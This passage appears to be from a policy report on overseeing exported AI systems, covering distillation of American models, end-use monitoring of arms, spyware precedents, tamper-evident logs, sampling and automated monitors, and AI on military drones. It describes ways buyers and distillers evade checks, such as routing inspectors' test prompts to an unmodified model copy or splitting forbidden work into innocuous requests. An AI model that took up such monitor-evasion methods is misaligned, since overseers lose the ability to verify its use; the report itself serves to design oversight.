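A single request from a distiller often looks ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the agencies' advisory, including nonstop use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits. But a company with offices in several time zones may also use the system nonstop, and one that has just bought a subscription for a big project may quickly reach its limit. Distillers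 can also avoid these signs by sending requests slowly or buying transcripts of other people's normal use.

In October Anthropic reported that its classifier, a program that detects attempts to extract reasoning, wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Many of the requests it blocks could still be harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller and the classifier catches 95% of those. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 from distillers and, at an error rate of 0.1%, 999 harmless ones. A seller with those figures could reasonably block individual requests, but should want more evidence before closing an account.

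### Restrictions by place, and bans

A seller can refuse connections, phone numbers and payment cards from countries it does not serve. This also turns away students, doctors and small businesses there, and sometimes a regular customer who is travelling. Anyone who connects through a server in a country the seller does serve can get past these blocks. Most of the accounts that Moonshot used to forward requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

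Banning a distiller's accounts stops further collection, but the distiller keeps what it has saved. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the company quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. This makes enforcement more effective when the accounts are linked correctly, but a mistake hurts more people. A company whose API key was stolen can lose its service through no fault of its own, so a contract should provide for a quick appeal and a replacement key.

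### Making the answers less useful

Since customer checks fail so often, AI developers have also changed what a distiller gets. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and newer versions make it harder to alter a conversation to make the model reveal the rest. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim on 12 October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic measured this itself and can count only the extraction it detects. Distillers can also still train on the final answers. Some developers had to rewrite software that used Claude, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic told customers that it had turned away significant revenue.

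The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security, providers could vary the style, limit the depth of reasoning or switch a suspect to a weaker model without saying so. For confirmed cases, the agencies also suggest altering the responses without notice. Distillers who knew about the changes would switch accounts, so secrecy makes sense, but a hospital wrongly flagged as a distiller might rely on a weaker model without knowing it. A buyer with safety-critical work should insist that the seller either deliver the agreed model or openly refuse the request.

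### American policy and the argument about competition

Congress took up distillation soon after OpenAI's February memo. In written testimony for an April hearing, Yusuf Mahmood told the House Select Committee on China that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese companies of distillation. ASIS International reports that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about attacks from China.

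In a White House memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation let foreign companies release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. The September advisory recommended better detection, altered responses and intelligence sharing among model developers, cloud companies and intermediaries. These recommendations give a foreign seller's customers no new legal duties. BIS's November rule affects distillation indirectly, because a developer needs chips to train a student model on the answers it has collected.

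Some of the conduct that Anthropic describes would be wrong whatever the customer did with the answers, because using stolen payment cards and false identities harms other people. Training on answers that a customer has paid for under its own name is less clearly wrong, since companies routinely buy rivals' products to learn from them and developers often distil their own models. Fortune (2026) presents the dispute as a question of where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

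American developers have also learned from one another's models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. If learning from outputs were theft in itself, the accusation would apply to both xAI and Moonshot.

A seller can forbid copying by contract and sue a customer that breaks the promise, but this is of little use against a company that used a false name and has its assets in China. The US government has a separate concern that a rival state's developers may gain dangerous abilities. Payment does not reduce that danger, because an honest Chinese customer that bought 13 million answers at full price would learn as much from them as MiniMax did. The security concern is therefore a reason to control who has access,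 whether or not anyone has cheated.

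## Monitoring use after the sale

Customer checks and sealed machines make it harder for a buyer to break the terms of a sale, but someone has to monitor use after delivery to find out whether the buyer has kept to them. Arms exporters call this end-use monitoring, and the United States runs one programme for arms sales by companies and another for sales by the government.

### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

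The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers defence goods that American companies export under the department's licences. The department's *End-use monitoring* regulation also applies the programme to technical data and services, so it could cover an AI model that the department treated as a military item. Officials can check a buyer before they approve the licence, before the goods leave or after they arrive. They try to confirm that the buyer exists, ordered the goods, and is storing and using them as agreed.

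The programme is small. In the 2025 fiscal year the department started more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It judged 27% of the closed cases unfavourable. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. Officials found 29 foreign parties unreliable, could not confirm the order or its receipt in 20 cases, could not confirm that the foreign party existed in nine, and found no secure storage in five. These figures add up to 118, but 27% of 350 is only about 95, so some cases presumably had more than one reason.

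An unfavourable result does not prove diversion, and the rate of such results is a poor guide to American arms exports as a whole. The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag parties for possible checks, so it tends to check where it expects trouble. The share of unfavourable results was more than 40% in 2019, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and still above a third in 2024. Regional rates vary more from year to year. The rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50% in a year, but the region accounted for only 4% of the checks started in 2025, or about 16.

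Through its Golden Sentry programme, the Defense Department monitors equipment that the US government itself supplies. Before delivery, the buyer's government gives assurances about use, resale and protection, according to *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring* by DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages the programme. Military staff at American embassies then check the equipment. Each embassy office must carry out at least one routine check a quarter, usually alongside other duties such as watching an exercise, according to training material from the Pentagon's DSCU. For sensitive items such as missiles and night-vision devices, officials visit every year, assess the security of the store and compare serial numbers with their records. One official told auditors that he always examined the seals on missile containers, and inspected the missile itself if a seal was broken.

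The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what happens when these checks find a problem. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) counted 158 possible violations in the Pentagon's tracker in February 2025. The tracker contained nothing about the progress or findings of the State Department's investigation for 76 of them. Twenty-three of the 53 open cases had reached the State Department more than three years earlier. In one closed case, an adversary had reportedly obtained an American anti-tank missile, and the official responsible told GAO that he had never investigated it. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had considered whether most of the others met the legal test for reporting.

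GAO also selected 12 incidents for closer study. While those incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the governments involved. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so it doesn't represent all buyers, but it gives a reason to doubt that a government will always delay a valuable sale over an unresolved violation.

Golden Sentry hardly monitors how buyers use equipment, which is a more serious gap for anyone selling AI. Defense officials told GAO in 2022 that they had designed the program to verify that recipients still had the equipment and were protecting it. They relied mainly on third parties to report misuse. In Guatemala, for example, American-supplied jeeps were used to intimidate the US Embassy, according to The Hill's *Guatemala used US-sourced jeeps to ‘intimidate’ US Embassy*. A serial-number check would not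 have detected this, because no jeeps were missing. In a passage quoted by three senators in a letter published by Vote Smart, the Pentagon called monitoring the operational use of weapons "not feasible", citing the volume of equipment, a lack of staff and the danger to them.

Better funding helps with custody. The Intercept (2025) reports that early Pentagon reviews criticised the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine, and that later ones found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks. Since 2022, the rules have also let a government in a war zone count its own stock and report the result. Weapons that other countries passed on to Ukraine were harder to track. GAO found that neither the State Department nor the Pentagon verified their delivery, even when the State Department had authorised the transfer.

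American law requires "reasonable assurance, to the extent practicable", in the words of DSCA's manual. For equipment, Golden Sentry can provide that assurance about custody, but much less about use. An AI sale needs much more assurance about use than about custody, because the presence of a weights file proves little and a buyer can break the contract without moving anything.

### What the Pegasus cases revealed

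Spyware is the nearest precedent for software whose seller stays involved after delivery. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone and copies its messages, calls and location. NSO sells it to governments under export licences from Israel's Defence Ministry, and each government promises to use it only against terrorism and serious crime. In December 2021, after journalists had reported widespread misuse, the ministry rewrote that promise to define terrorism and serious crime. The new text said that criticising a government is not terrorism and warned buyers that they could lose the system if they broke the terms.

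NSO maintained that its customers operated Pegasus and chose the targets, and that the company had no access to the information they collected. It could ask a customer for its logs when somebody complained. It could also block phone numbers from particular countries and disconnect a customer.

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 phones. Papers that the American court unsealed in November 2024 showed that a customer's operator only had to enter the target's phone number, and the system then installed the spyware automatically. WhatsApp argued from this that NSO controlled the whole process of retrieving the data, while NSO continued to say that its customers ran the system. The papers also showed that NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse.

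The judge held NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. That October, the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. NSO's supervision of its customers had not prevented the attacks. WhatsApp's engineers detected them, and researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab then identified more than 100 activists, journalists and other members of civil society among the targets.

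An English family case suggests that NSO could learn a good deal about how a customer used Pegasus when it chose to investigate. The High Court found that agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed, had used the spyware against his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers. In August 2020 NSO had arranged for someone to warn one of those lawyers, and it later ended the customer's contract. By then the customer had broken into the phones, so disconnecting it could only prevent further attacks.

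A government that has licensed a product for export, and perhaps uses it, may not want a foreign court to see how it works. In WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, the company offered to show some of the Pegasus code only in Israel and only to an Israeli citizen, which the judge considered impracticable. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Israeli officials had seized documents from NSO to keep them out of the case.

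Two differences make an AI system harder to supervise than Pegasus. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that Pegasus exploits, so its customers need a steady supply of new methods from NSO, while a buyer with readable weights can keep using the model without the seller's help. Pegasus also leaves traces on victims' phones, which is how researchers found so many cases. If a police force uses a model to choose which dissidents to arrest, the people it arrests have no similar traces to examine.

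### Four things to check

An overseer would want to know who uses the exported system, what they use it for, where it runs and whether anyone has altered it.

| Question | Evidence | Who has it | What it misses when the system is offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it? | Account logs, compared with staff lists and door records | The seller under hosted access; otherwise the buyer | Borrowed logins, and everything since the last visit |
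| What for? | The text of requests and answers, or an automated review of it | The same | Sessions that the buyer deletes or never records |
| Where does it run? | Attestation reports, location checks, chip counts and site visits | The seller or an inspector; the host state may hold import records | A move between visits, and any copy outside the sealed system |
| Has anyone altered it? | File fingerprints, attestation reports and tests of the installed version | Whoever runs the tests | A change that the buyer reverses before the inspector arrives |

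A seller that hosts the system already has most of the evidence of how the buyer uses it, and has to decide how much to review. When the system runs on the buyer's premises, the buyer produces the evidence about its own use, so the overseer needs ways to detect missing records.

One way to protect a usage log from tampering is to have the machine add to each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who deletes or changes a session then breaks the chain from that point on. A buyer could still cut off the end of the log or restore an old copy of the whole machine. To prevent that, the hardware also has to keep a counter that nobody can turn back. An air-gapped system can store such a log until an inspector collects it. If inspectors visit every 90 days and violations are spread evenly, the overseer would learn of a violation 45 days late on average.

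Counting the buyer's chips helps an inspector test whether the log is complete. Suppose the buyer has 16 chips running a model that activates 50 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes 100 billion operations. If each chip sustains 40 trillion operations a second, the machine can process 6,400 tokens a second, or about 550 million a day. If the log shows 100 million tokens a day while the electricity meter shows the chips working around the clock, up to 450 million are unexplained. The gap may have an innocent cause, such as badly configured software, but the inspector can ask the buyer about it. The method fails if the buyer runs a second copy of the model on chips that the inspector has never seen.

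Host states could supply some of these figures. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These records are meant to reveal smuggled chips, but they would also give an overseer figures that did not come from the buyer.

An inspector can check whether anyone has altered the model by comparing a fingerprint of the installed weights with the original's. This check is enough if the contract forbids any change. If the contract allows fine-tuning, permitted changes will also alter the fingerprint, so the inspector has to test how the model behaves, for example by asking it for help with the weapons work that the contract rules out. If the alteration changes 1% of answers, asking 299 varied questions gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer (1 − 0.99^299).

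The buyer may recognise the test, though, and could send the inspector's questions to an unmodified copy of the model. Volkswagen did something similar when it built cars whose software detected an emissions test and cut emissions until the test ended. Inspectors can make such evasion harder by choosing the machine themselves, arriving with little notice, and mixing test questions into ordinary traffic.

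### How many sessions to read

Reading a random sample of sessions is the most direct way to find out what the buyer uses the system for. A session here means one conversation or one task. If a share p of all sessions are violations, the chance of seeing at least one in a sample of n is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one session in 10,000 is a violation, the overseer has to read about 30,000 sessions (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work for one person. As a rule of thumb, the sample has to be about three times the number of sessions per violation, so a rate of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 sessions.

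The calculation assumes that readers recognise every violation they see. A request to plan a missile strike may be obvious, but a request to tidy up a spreadsheet of coordinates is not. If readers recognise only half of the violations they see, the sample has to double to about 60,000, and if they recognise one in ten, it has to rise to 300,000. A careful buyer could also split a forbidden project into dozens of requests that each look harmless. Readers would then have to review everything that one user did over several weeks, because no sample of single sessions would reveal the project.

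The overseer must also draw the sample at random from all the sessions. The formula does not apply if the buyer chooses the sample or keeps its sensitive work on an unlogged machine.

Random sampling saves little effort when the buyer is small. If a ministry has 100,000 sessions a year and ten are violations, the overseer would have to read nearly 26,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 10,000 sessions and a single violation, the overseer would have to read 9,500. For a very large service, sampling can miss many violations. If 30,000 randomly sampled sessions are clean, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 10,000 of all sessions is a violation. In a service with 10 million sessions a month, that could still mean as many as 1,000 violations.

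### Protecting the buyer's secrets

Few governments would let a foreign company read 30,000 of their sessions. A health ministry's requests contain patient records. An intelligence service's requests show whom it is watching and what it does not know, and that information may be more valuable to a foreign state than the answers. An American seller also cannot promise to keep such material from its own government, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with the proper legal order make a company hand over data it stores abroad.

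A partial remedy is to run a program beside the model that compares each session with an agreed list of forbidden uses. The program keeps suspicious sessions for a person to examine and discards its results for the rest. On sealed hardware, attestation can assure both parties that the agreed program is the one running.

Using a program to flag sessions for review greatly reduces the reading. If a million sessions include 100 violations, and the program flags 1% of the sessions and catches 90 of the violations, then about one in 111 of the 10,000 flagged sessions contains a violation. A reader who samples about 330 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Blue Lantern's watch list works on the same principle.

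But 9,910 of the flagged sessions are harmless, and the buyer will not want a foreigner to read those either. The other ten violations are among the 990,000 unflagged sessions, which nobody would otherwise read. They may also be the worst ones, because the program is most likely to miss uses that its designers did not think of. An overseer should therefore also read a small random sample of the unflagged sessions, but this would only catch a large-scale failure of the program. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten violations, the overseer would have to read more than 250,000 sessions.

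To limit what information leaves the buyer's site, a reviewer with the buyer's security clearance could examine flagged sessions first and pass on only confirmed violations. The buyer could also restrict the program's reports to a short code. One of 16 codes each week amounts to 4 bits, or 208 bits a year, which is enough to raise an alarm but far too little to transmit patient records. The seller would learn that the program had found, say, suspected weapons work, and could then use a contractual right to inspect.

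The buyer also has reason to suspect that the monitoring is a cover for spying, since a program that searches for missile designs could just as easily search for a minister's name. Letting the buyer inspect the list of forbidden uses would address this suspicion, but it would also show a dishonest buyer what to avoid. As a compromise, the buyer could see every category on the list, while only an auditor whom both sides trust sees the detailed tests. Some intelligence services would probably still refuse, and a seller that requires monitoring should then refuse the sale.

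### Choosing the overseer

The seller knows the system best and is usually the first to notice unusual patterns of use. If it hosts the system, it needs no permission to monitor use beyond what the contract and privacy law require. But it may lose a contract each time it reports a customer. NSO disconnected customers, but it decided which complaints to pursue, and the public could not check those decisions.

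The exporting government can impose penalties and withhold future licences. It can also draw on intelligence about the buyer, which is how officials learned of two of the incidents in the Pentagon's tracker. The government's weakness as a monitor is that it also wants other things from the buyer. One Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of disturbing relations with the host country.

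The US Commerce Department has this conflict because it both promotes exports and checks how buyers use them. GAO found that the department's trade promotion staff might introduce a firearms distributor to American exporters and later have to conduct an end-use check on it. The department had no guidance on keeping those duties apart. It now also promotes packages of American AI abroad and licenses the export of the chips in them, so the same embassy officer could recommend a buyer and later inspect it.

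A joint body of the two governments would be easier for the buyer to accept, particularly if its inspectors came from both countries. States already admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to very sensitive sites, though they can reject individual inspectors. But the agency mostly verifies amounts of nuclear material, which can't be copied the way model weights can. If both governments had to agree on each finding, a joint body could also fail in the most important cases, when the buyer's government was breaking the rules.

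An independent auditor has no sale or alliance to protect, but it needs an income, and if the buyer can choose and dismiss it, it has a reason to overlook violations. The contract can address this conflict of interest by requiring both parties to pay into a fund for the auditor and to agree before either replaces it. The auditor also needs people who understand AI systems and hold the right security clearances, who are scarce in most countries.

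Several parties can share oversight. For most sales of sealed hardware, an auditor could read the flagged sessions, the seller could receive attestation reports and the coded alarms, and the exporting government could receive a yearly certificate and an immediate report of any confirmed violation. The agreement should specify which incidents the auditor must report and how soon. Pentagon staff had no such guidance from the State Department and used their own judgement about what to report and when. In one case, the State Department heard of a possible violation more than a year after other officials had.

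The agreement also needs a rule for buyers that refuse inspections. Refusal is already the most common problem in Blue Lantern's figures, and it leaves the overseer without proof of either compliance or misuse. The agreement could, for example, treat two refused visits as a breach, so the seller can act without proving misuse.

### Duties already agreed

The monitoring duties that governments have set so far mainly concern chips and customers. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would have made some exporters account for the controlled items entering and leaving each facility and update the records at least every six months, but BIS withdrew it. Under the November 2026 rule that replaced it, BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of foreign data centres' customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American companies exempt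 from the rule's country licences must report monthly, as Katten notes. None of these duties, nor the licence for a change of use, requires anyone to examine what a model is doing.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a broader pledge, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All nine belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. The organisers expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign later that week, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact*.

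In the full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories declare a "common understanding" that they need to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The definition also covers technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously endanger the participants' security. The weights of a leading model would easily count as software or knowledge, though the text does not mention model weights by name. On a natural reading, the pledge therefore applies to both unauthorised sharing and some unauthorised deployment.

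The San Francisco declaration imposes no specific obligations and contains no inspections, reporting duties, deadlines or penalties. The Italian outlet Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* describes it as a non-binding political understanding that allocates no money. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that it creates neither a common control list nor a legally binding export regime. The signatories reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so any legal force has to come from each country's own law.

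The declaration may still lead to firmer arrangements. It commits the participants to setting up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, including one on security and resilience. That group could agree on common logs or let one country's inspectors rely on another's findings. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the declaration doesn't specify how governments will carry out their commitments or how the public can judge the results. A related American proposal, worth up to $50 million, would use cryptographic records to verify cargo, starting in Panama. This might help trace chip shipments, but it wouldn't help trace model weights.

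Some signatories have a commercial reason to go further than the declaration. Chiara Spina of the business school Insead told The National, in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, that the Emirates could gain an advantage from data centres that "proved to be extremely safe". Proving this would require letting outsiders in to check. The declaration gives a company selling a model to Abu Dhabi or Doha no inspection rights, so the company has to write them into the contract until the government there accepts inspection as a duty.

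## Supplying AI to foreign armed forces

Armed forces are among the buyers least willing to let a foreign seller see how they use a system, and they take equipment to places where an enemy can capture it. They buy planning and intelligence software that runs in data centres and headquarters, such as the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. They also buy much smaller models that run on drones and other weapons, steering them or recognising their targets.

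### What changes when the buyer is an army

A military AI system has to keep working when the enemy jams radio signals or cuts cables, so its weights have to be on the drone, vehicle or field server that uses them. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cites a report by the American think tank CSIS on software that guides a small piloted drone over the last stretch of its flight. The software raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80% because the drone no longer needed a steady radio link or a highly skilled pilot. One or two drones could often do a job that used to take eight or nine.

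Armies also lose equipment all the time. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion supplied Ukraine with 33,000 AI strike kits for drones, according to CNews' *Западные военные БПЛА на ИИ станут обучать на украинских боевых данных* (2026). If only one kit in 10,000 came down intact enough for the enemy to read its memory, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 96% (1 − 0.9999^33,000). The rate is invented, but it shows why anyone selling this many kits should assume the enemy will eventually read the memory of at least one.

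Larger systems can fall into enemy hands too. In April 2001 an American reconnaissance plane had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan after a collision, and its crew managed to destroy only part of the secret material on board. Soldiers abandoning a field server may have even less time. If the weights are encrypted, the soldiers only need to destroy the device that holds the key.

A remote cut-off reassures sellers in civilian trade, but it is a weakness in a weapon. An enemy could disable the weapon by learning and sending the shutdown command, or by jamming the renewal signal. Buyers also worry about the supplier's government. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that his company SpaceX had slowed its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine. He also wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield, a related service that the US government owns.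 The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) reports that President Trump denied responsibility.

Suppliers also can hardly monitor use in the usual ways, because armies guard the requests they send to a model as closely as intelligence services do. The German vice admiral Thomas Daum said that giving industry staff access to national datasets was "out of the question".

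### Maven in NATO and Poland

NATO completed its purchase of Palantir's Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NCIA, the NATO agency that bought the system, reports in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that the purchase took only six months from the first statement of requirements. The software combines intelligence and supports targeting and planning, using large language models and other kinds of AI. NATO held no competition. Rozouvan (2025), in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, reports that Maven was already in use across nine member nations.

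NATO declared the Maven system fully technically capable in June 2026. The Bulgarian article *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина* explains that this meant Maven could run on NATO's secret network. NATO still had to connect all the data feeds and train all the staff.

In October Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, told Reuters that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off. He said customers had full operational control of the software and could run it without Palantir. They decide whether Palantir employees help, and any who do are citizens of the customer's country with the necessary security clearance.

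A buyer can have operational control of the software without holding every model inside it. A platform like Maven can use language models from several developers, and NATO plans to add new ones. If one of them ran as a hosted service, its developer could withdraw it even though Palantir could not shut off the platform. NCIA did not announce who holds the weights or who updates them.

Poland's Defence Ministry says that on 27 November 2026 it signed a five-year contract for Palantir's Maven worth about $300 million (also reported in Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that every branch of the Polish armed forces will use the system, under the name Saturn, after three years of tests and discussions. According to Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir* (2026), the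 minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, promised that the armed forces would have sole possession of the keys, servers and information, and that Palantir would have no remote access.

Notizie.it's *Polonia, accordo con Palantir da 300 milioni per l’AI militare* (2026) points out that no independent technical check supports the ministry's assurances. The assurances also don't cover how Poland will get updates. If Palantir has no remote access, Polish staff must install each new version themselves and can refuse one they don't trust, but they would still depend on Palantir to write the updates.

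The table sets out what governments and suppliers have made public about both kinds of product.

| Question | NATO's Maven | Poland's Maven | Models on drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Not public; Palantir says customers control the software | The armed forces hold the servers and keys, according to the ministry | Whoever has the drone |
| Who updates them? | Not public | Not public; Polish staff would have to install updates | Rarely public; presumably the maker supplies new versions and the army installs them |
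| What can the supplier see? | What NATO allows its staff to see | Nothing remotely, according to the ministry | Test results, where its staff work with the troops |

The last entry applies to Helsing, a German company that makes the HX-2 strike drone. Responding to reports that many HX-2s had failed to fly or crashed soon after take-off, a spokesperson told the broadcaster DW that Helsing staff were testing the drone at the front with Ukrainian forces. A country at war may give a supplier considerable access if this helps to fix such faults, whereas Germany, which is at peace, has refused access to its data.

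### Small models on weapons

An AI model that a drone uses to find vehicles in camera images may have only 10 million parameters, which take up 10 megabytes at 8 bits each. The 1-terabyte model from the earlier example is 100,000 times as large. Someone could send the drone's model over a 10-megabit-per-second line in eight seconds, so limits on outgoing data give it no useful protection.

The computers that run such models are also easy to obtain. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that Helsing and the American drone maker Skydio, among others, use Nvidia's small Jetson computers. Hubina's (2025) *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found one of these, a Jetson Orin, inside a Chinese minicomputer in a Russian V2U drone. An American AI component had reached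 a Russian weapon, but the find does not show who diverted it or where.

The V2U also shows that such a drone may need little contact with its operator. Bondar (2026), writing for CSIS, concludes that it is probably fully autonomous, because the drones Ukraine examined lacked the radio parts an operator would need to control them. According to The Decoder, CSIS has also said that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield finds, selects and attacks targets entirely by itself. That statement is consistent with Bondar's conclusion only if it refers to Ukraine's own systems.

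### Captured and diverted systems

*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators took apart a Russian drone in August and found unencrypted object-recognition software on a Jetson Orin, with readable code. A drone that recognises objects without a communications link has to carry the model's weights as well as its code. If the weights were also unencrypted, the investigators could have copied them in seconds.

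Russia has captured Western-made systems as well. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces dismantled an American-made Hornet, a strike drone with a range of up to 150 kilometres. The article says they reverse-engineered the hardware but did not gain the advantage of its proprietary software. It relies on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which may have no way of knowing what Russian engineers could read.

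Other reports are weaker still:

- A Russian Telegram channel published pictures of debris that appeared to come from an HX-2, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia complains German AI-powered HX-2 drones are now hunting targets* (2026).
- Russian state media said that troops had shot down a Portuguese Tekever AR3 reconnaissance drone, largely intact, and sent it to a military research institute. Mediafax's *Rusia susține că a capturat o dronă occidentală rară* (2026) found no independent confirmation.
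- Russia's security service claimed to have seized 24 small attack drones with Western-made "neural control modules", according to HotNews.ro's *Rusia spune că ucrainenii au folosit baloane, remorci și drone*.

A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had reached Libya despite an arms embargo. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone in that mode.

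Nearly all the evidence about captures comes from the two sides in the war or media close to them. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, and a captor that learned something useful would probably keep quiet about it. None of these accounts describes a captor copying a model from a drone and using it in its own weapons.

### What a captor gains

A force that captures a drone may have little reason to use a copy of its AI model in its own drones. A state that already builds drones in large numbers can probably make something similar. One Ukrainian company mass-produces a guidance module that costs $50–100, and the developers of ZIR, a recognition system whose hardware is about the size of a bar of soap, trained it on publicly available data.

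The training data is harder to replace. Ukraine has millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. According to CNews, it has built a platform where allies can train models on this data without receiving the sensitive material. Capturing a drone wouldn't expose the collection, since a million images of half a megabyte each would fill 500 gigabytes, 50,000 times the size of the 10-megabyte model. But the captor could distil the copied model by running its own drone footage through it and training another model on the outputs.

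Knowing the model's weaknesses is probably worth more. With the weights, engineers can calculate which changes to a tank's paint or outline would do most to stop the model recognising it. They can test thousands of patterns on a computer before painting one vehicle. The drone may also hold images that could reveal its planned route, since some drones navigate by comparing the ground with images the operator loads before the flight.

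How long this knowledge stays useful depends on how quickly the model changes. Ukrainian specialists who dismantle Russian drones say they usually need four to six months to develop an effective countermeasure, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three (Kyiv Independent, *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, 2026). A seller that retrained its model every two or three months might stay ahead in the same way, provided each version corrected the weaknesses of the last. But those figures come mostly from work on hardware, and an enemy with the weights might find a suitable camouflage pattern much faster.

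### Testing the established safeguards on a captured drone

Arms exporters already have four ways to limit the damage when advanced equipment reaches the wrong hands. An enemy might, for example, recover a drone and copy the AI model on it.

**Export versions.** The Soviet Union sold some allies T-72 tanks with weaker armour than its own. A seller of AI can likewise export an older model or one that recognises fewer targets, so that an enemy who captures it doesn't get the best version. This leaves the ally with a less capable system in battle. CSIS found that the range of target recognition in Ukraine had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36, so the older version leaves far less time to react.

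The seller also has to leave out of the model any ability it wants to keep from a captor, because a captor can remove a filter that only hides some answers. This can be difficult when the same ability also has a protective use. If a drone recognises the seller's tanks in order to avoid them, a captor could make it attack them just by changing its target list.

**Anti-tamper design.** A drone can store its model encrypted and receive the key just before launch, in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. A drone like the Hornet flies for a couple of hours at most, so a short-lived key is much less of a burden than it would be in a hospital. If this works, anyone who captures the drone gets only an unreadable file. It fails if the drone lands with its power on and skilled engineers reach it quickly, or if the enemy captures the ground station that issues the keys. Tamper sensors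 add protection, but a false alarm in 1% of 33,000 kits would disable 330 weapons. Expensive casings also make little sense on a drone that costs $5,000–12,000. None of these measures helps once the enemy has a readable copy of the model.

**Separate approval to release technology.** In the United States, approval to sell a weapon doesn't automatically cover the secret information behind it, which officials review separately. For an AI drone, they could release the finished model but withhold the training images, source code and test results. An enemy who captured the drone would then find only what it needs to fly. This is the most dependable of the four safeguards, because nobody can extract material that was never on board. Officials can strengthen it by assuming that the enemy will eventually read everything they release to the front.

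**Consent before transfer.** Buyers of American arms must get US government approval before passing them to another country. Such rules can work between friendly states. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, and Germany complied. Consent rules don't stop an enemy from taking a drone from the battlefield. A consent clause can still help if it requires the buyer to report losses quickly, so that the seller can change the keys and retrain the model. The clause should also cover versions the buyer has fine-tuned, or the buyer might claim the new weights as its own.

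### Sellers outside the United States

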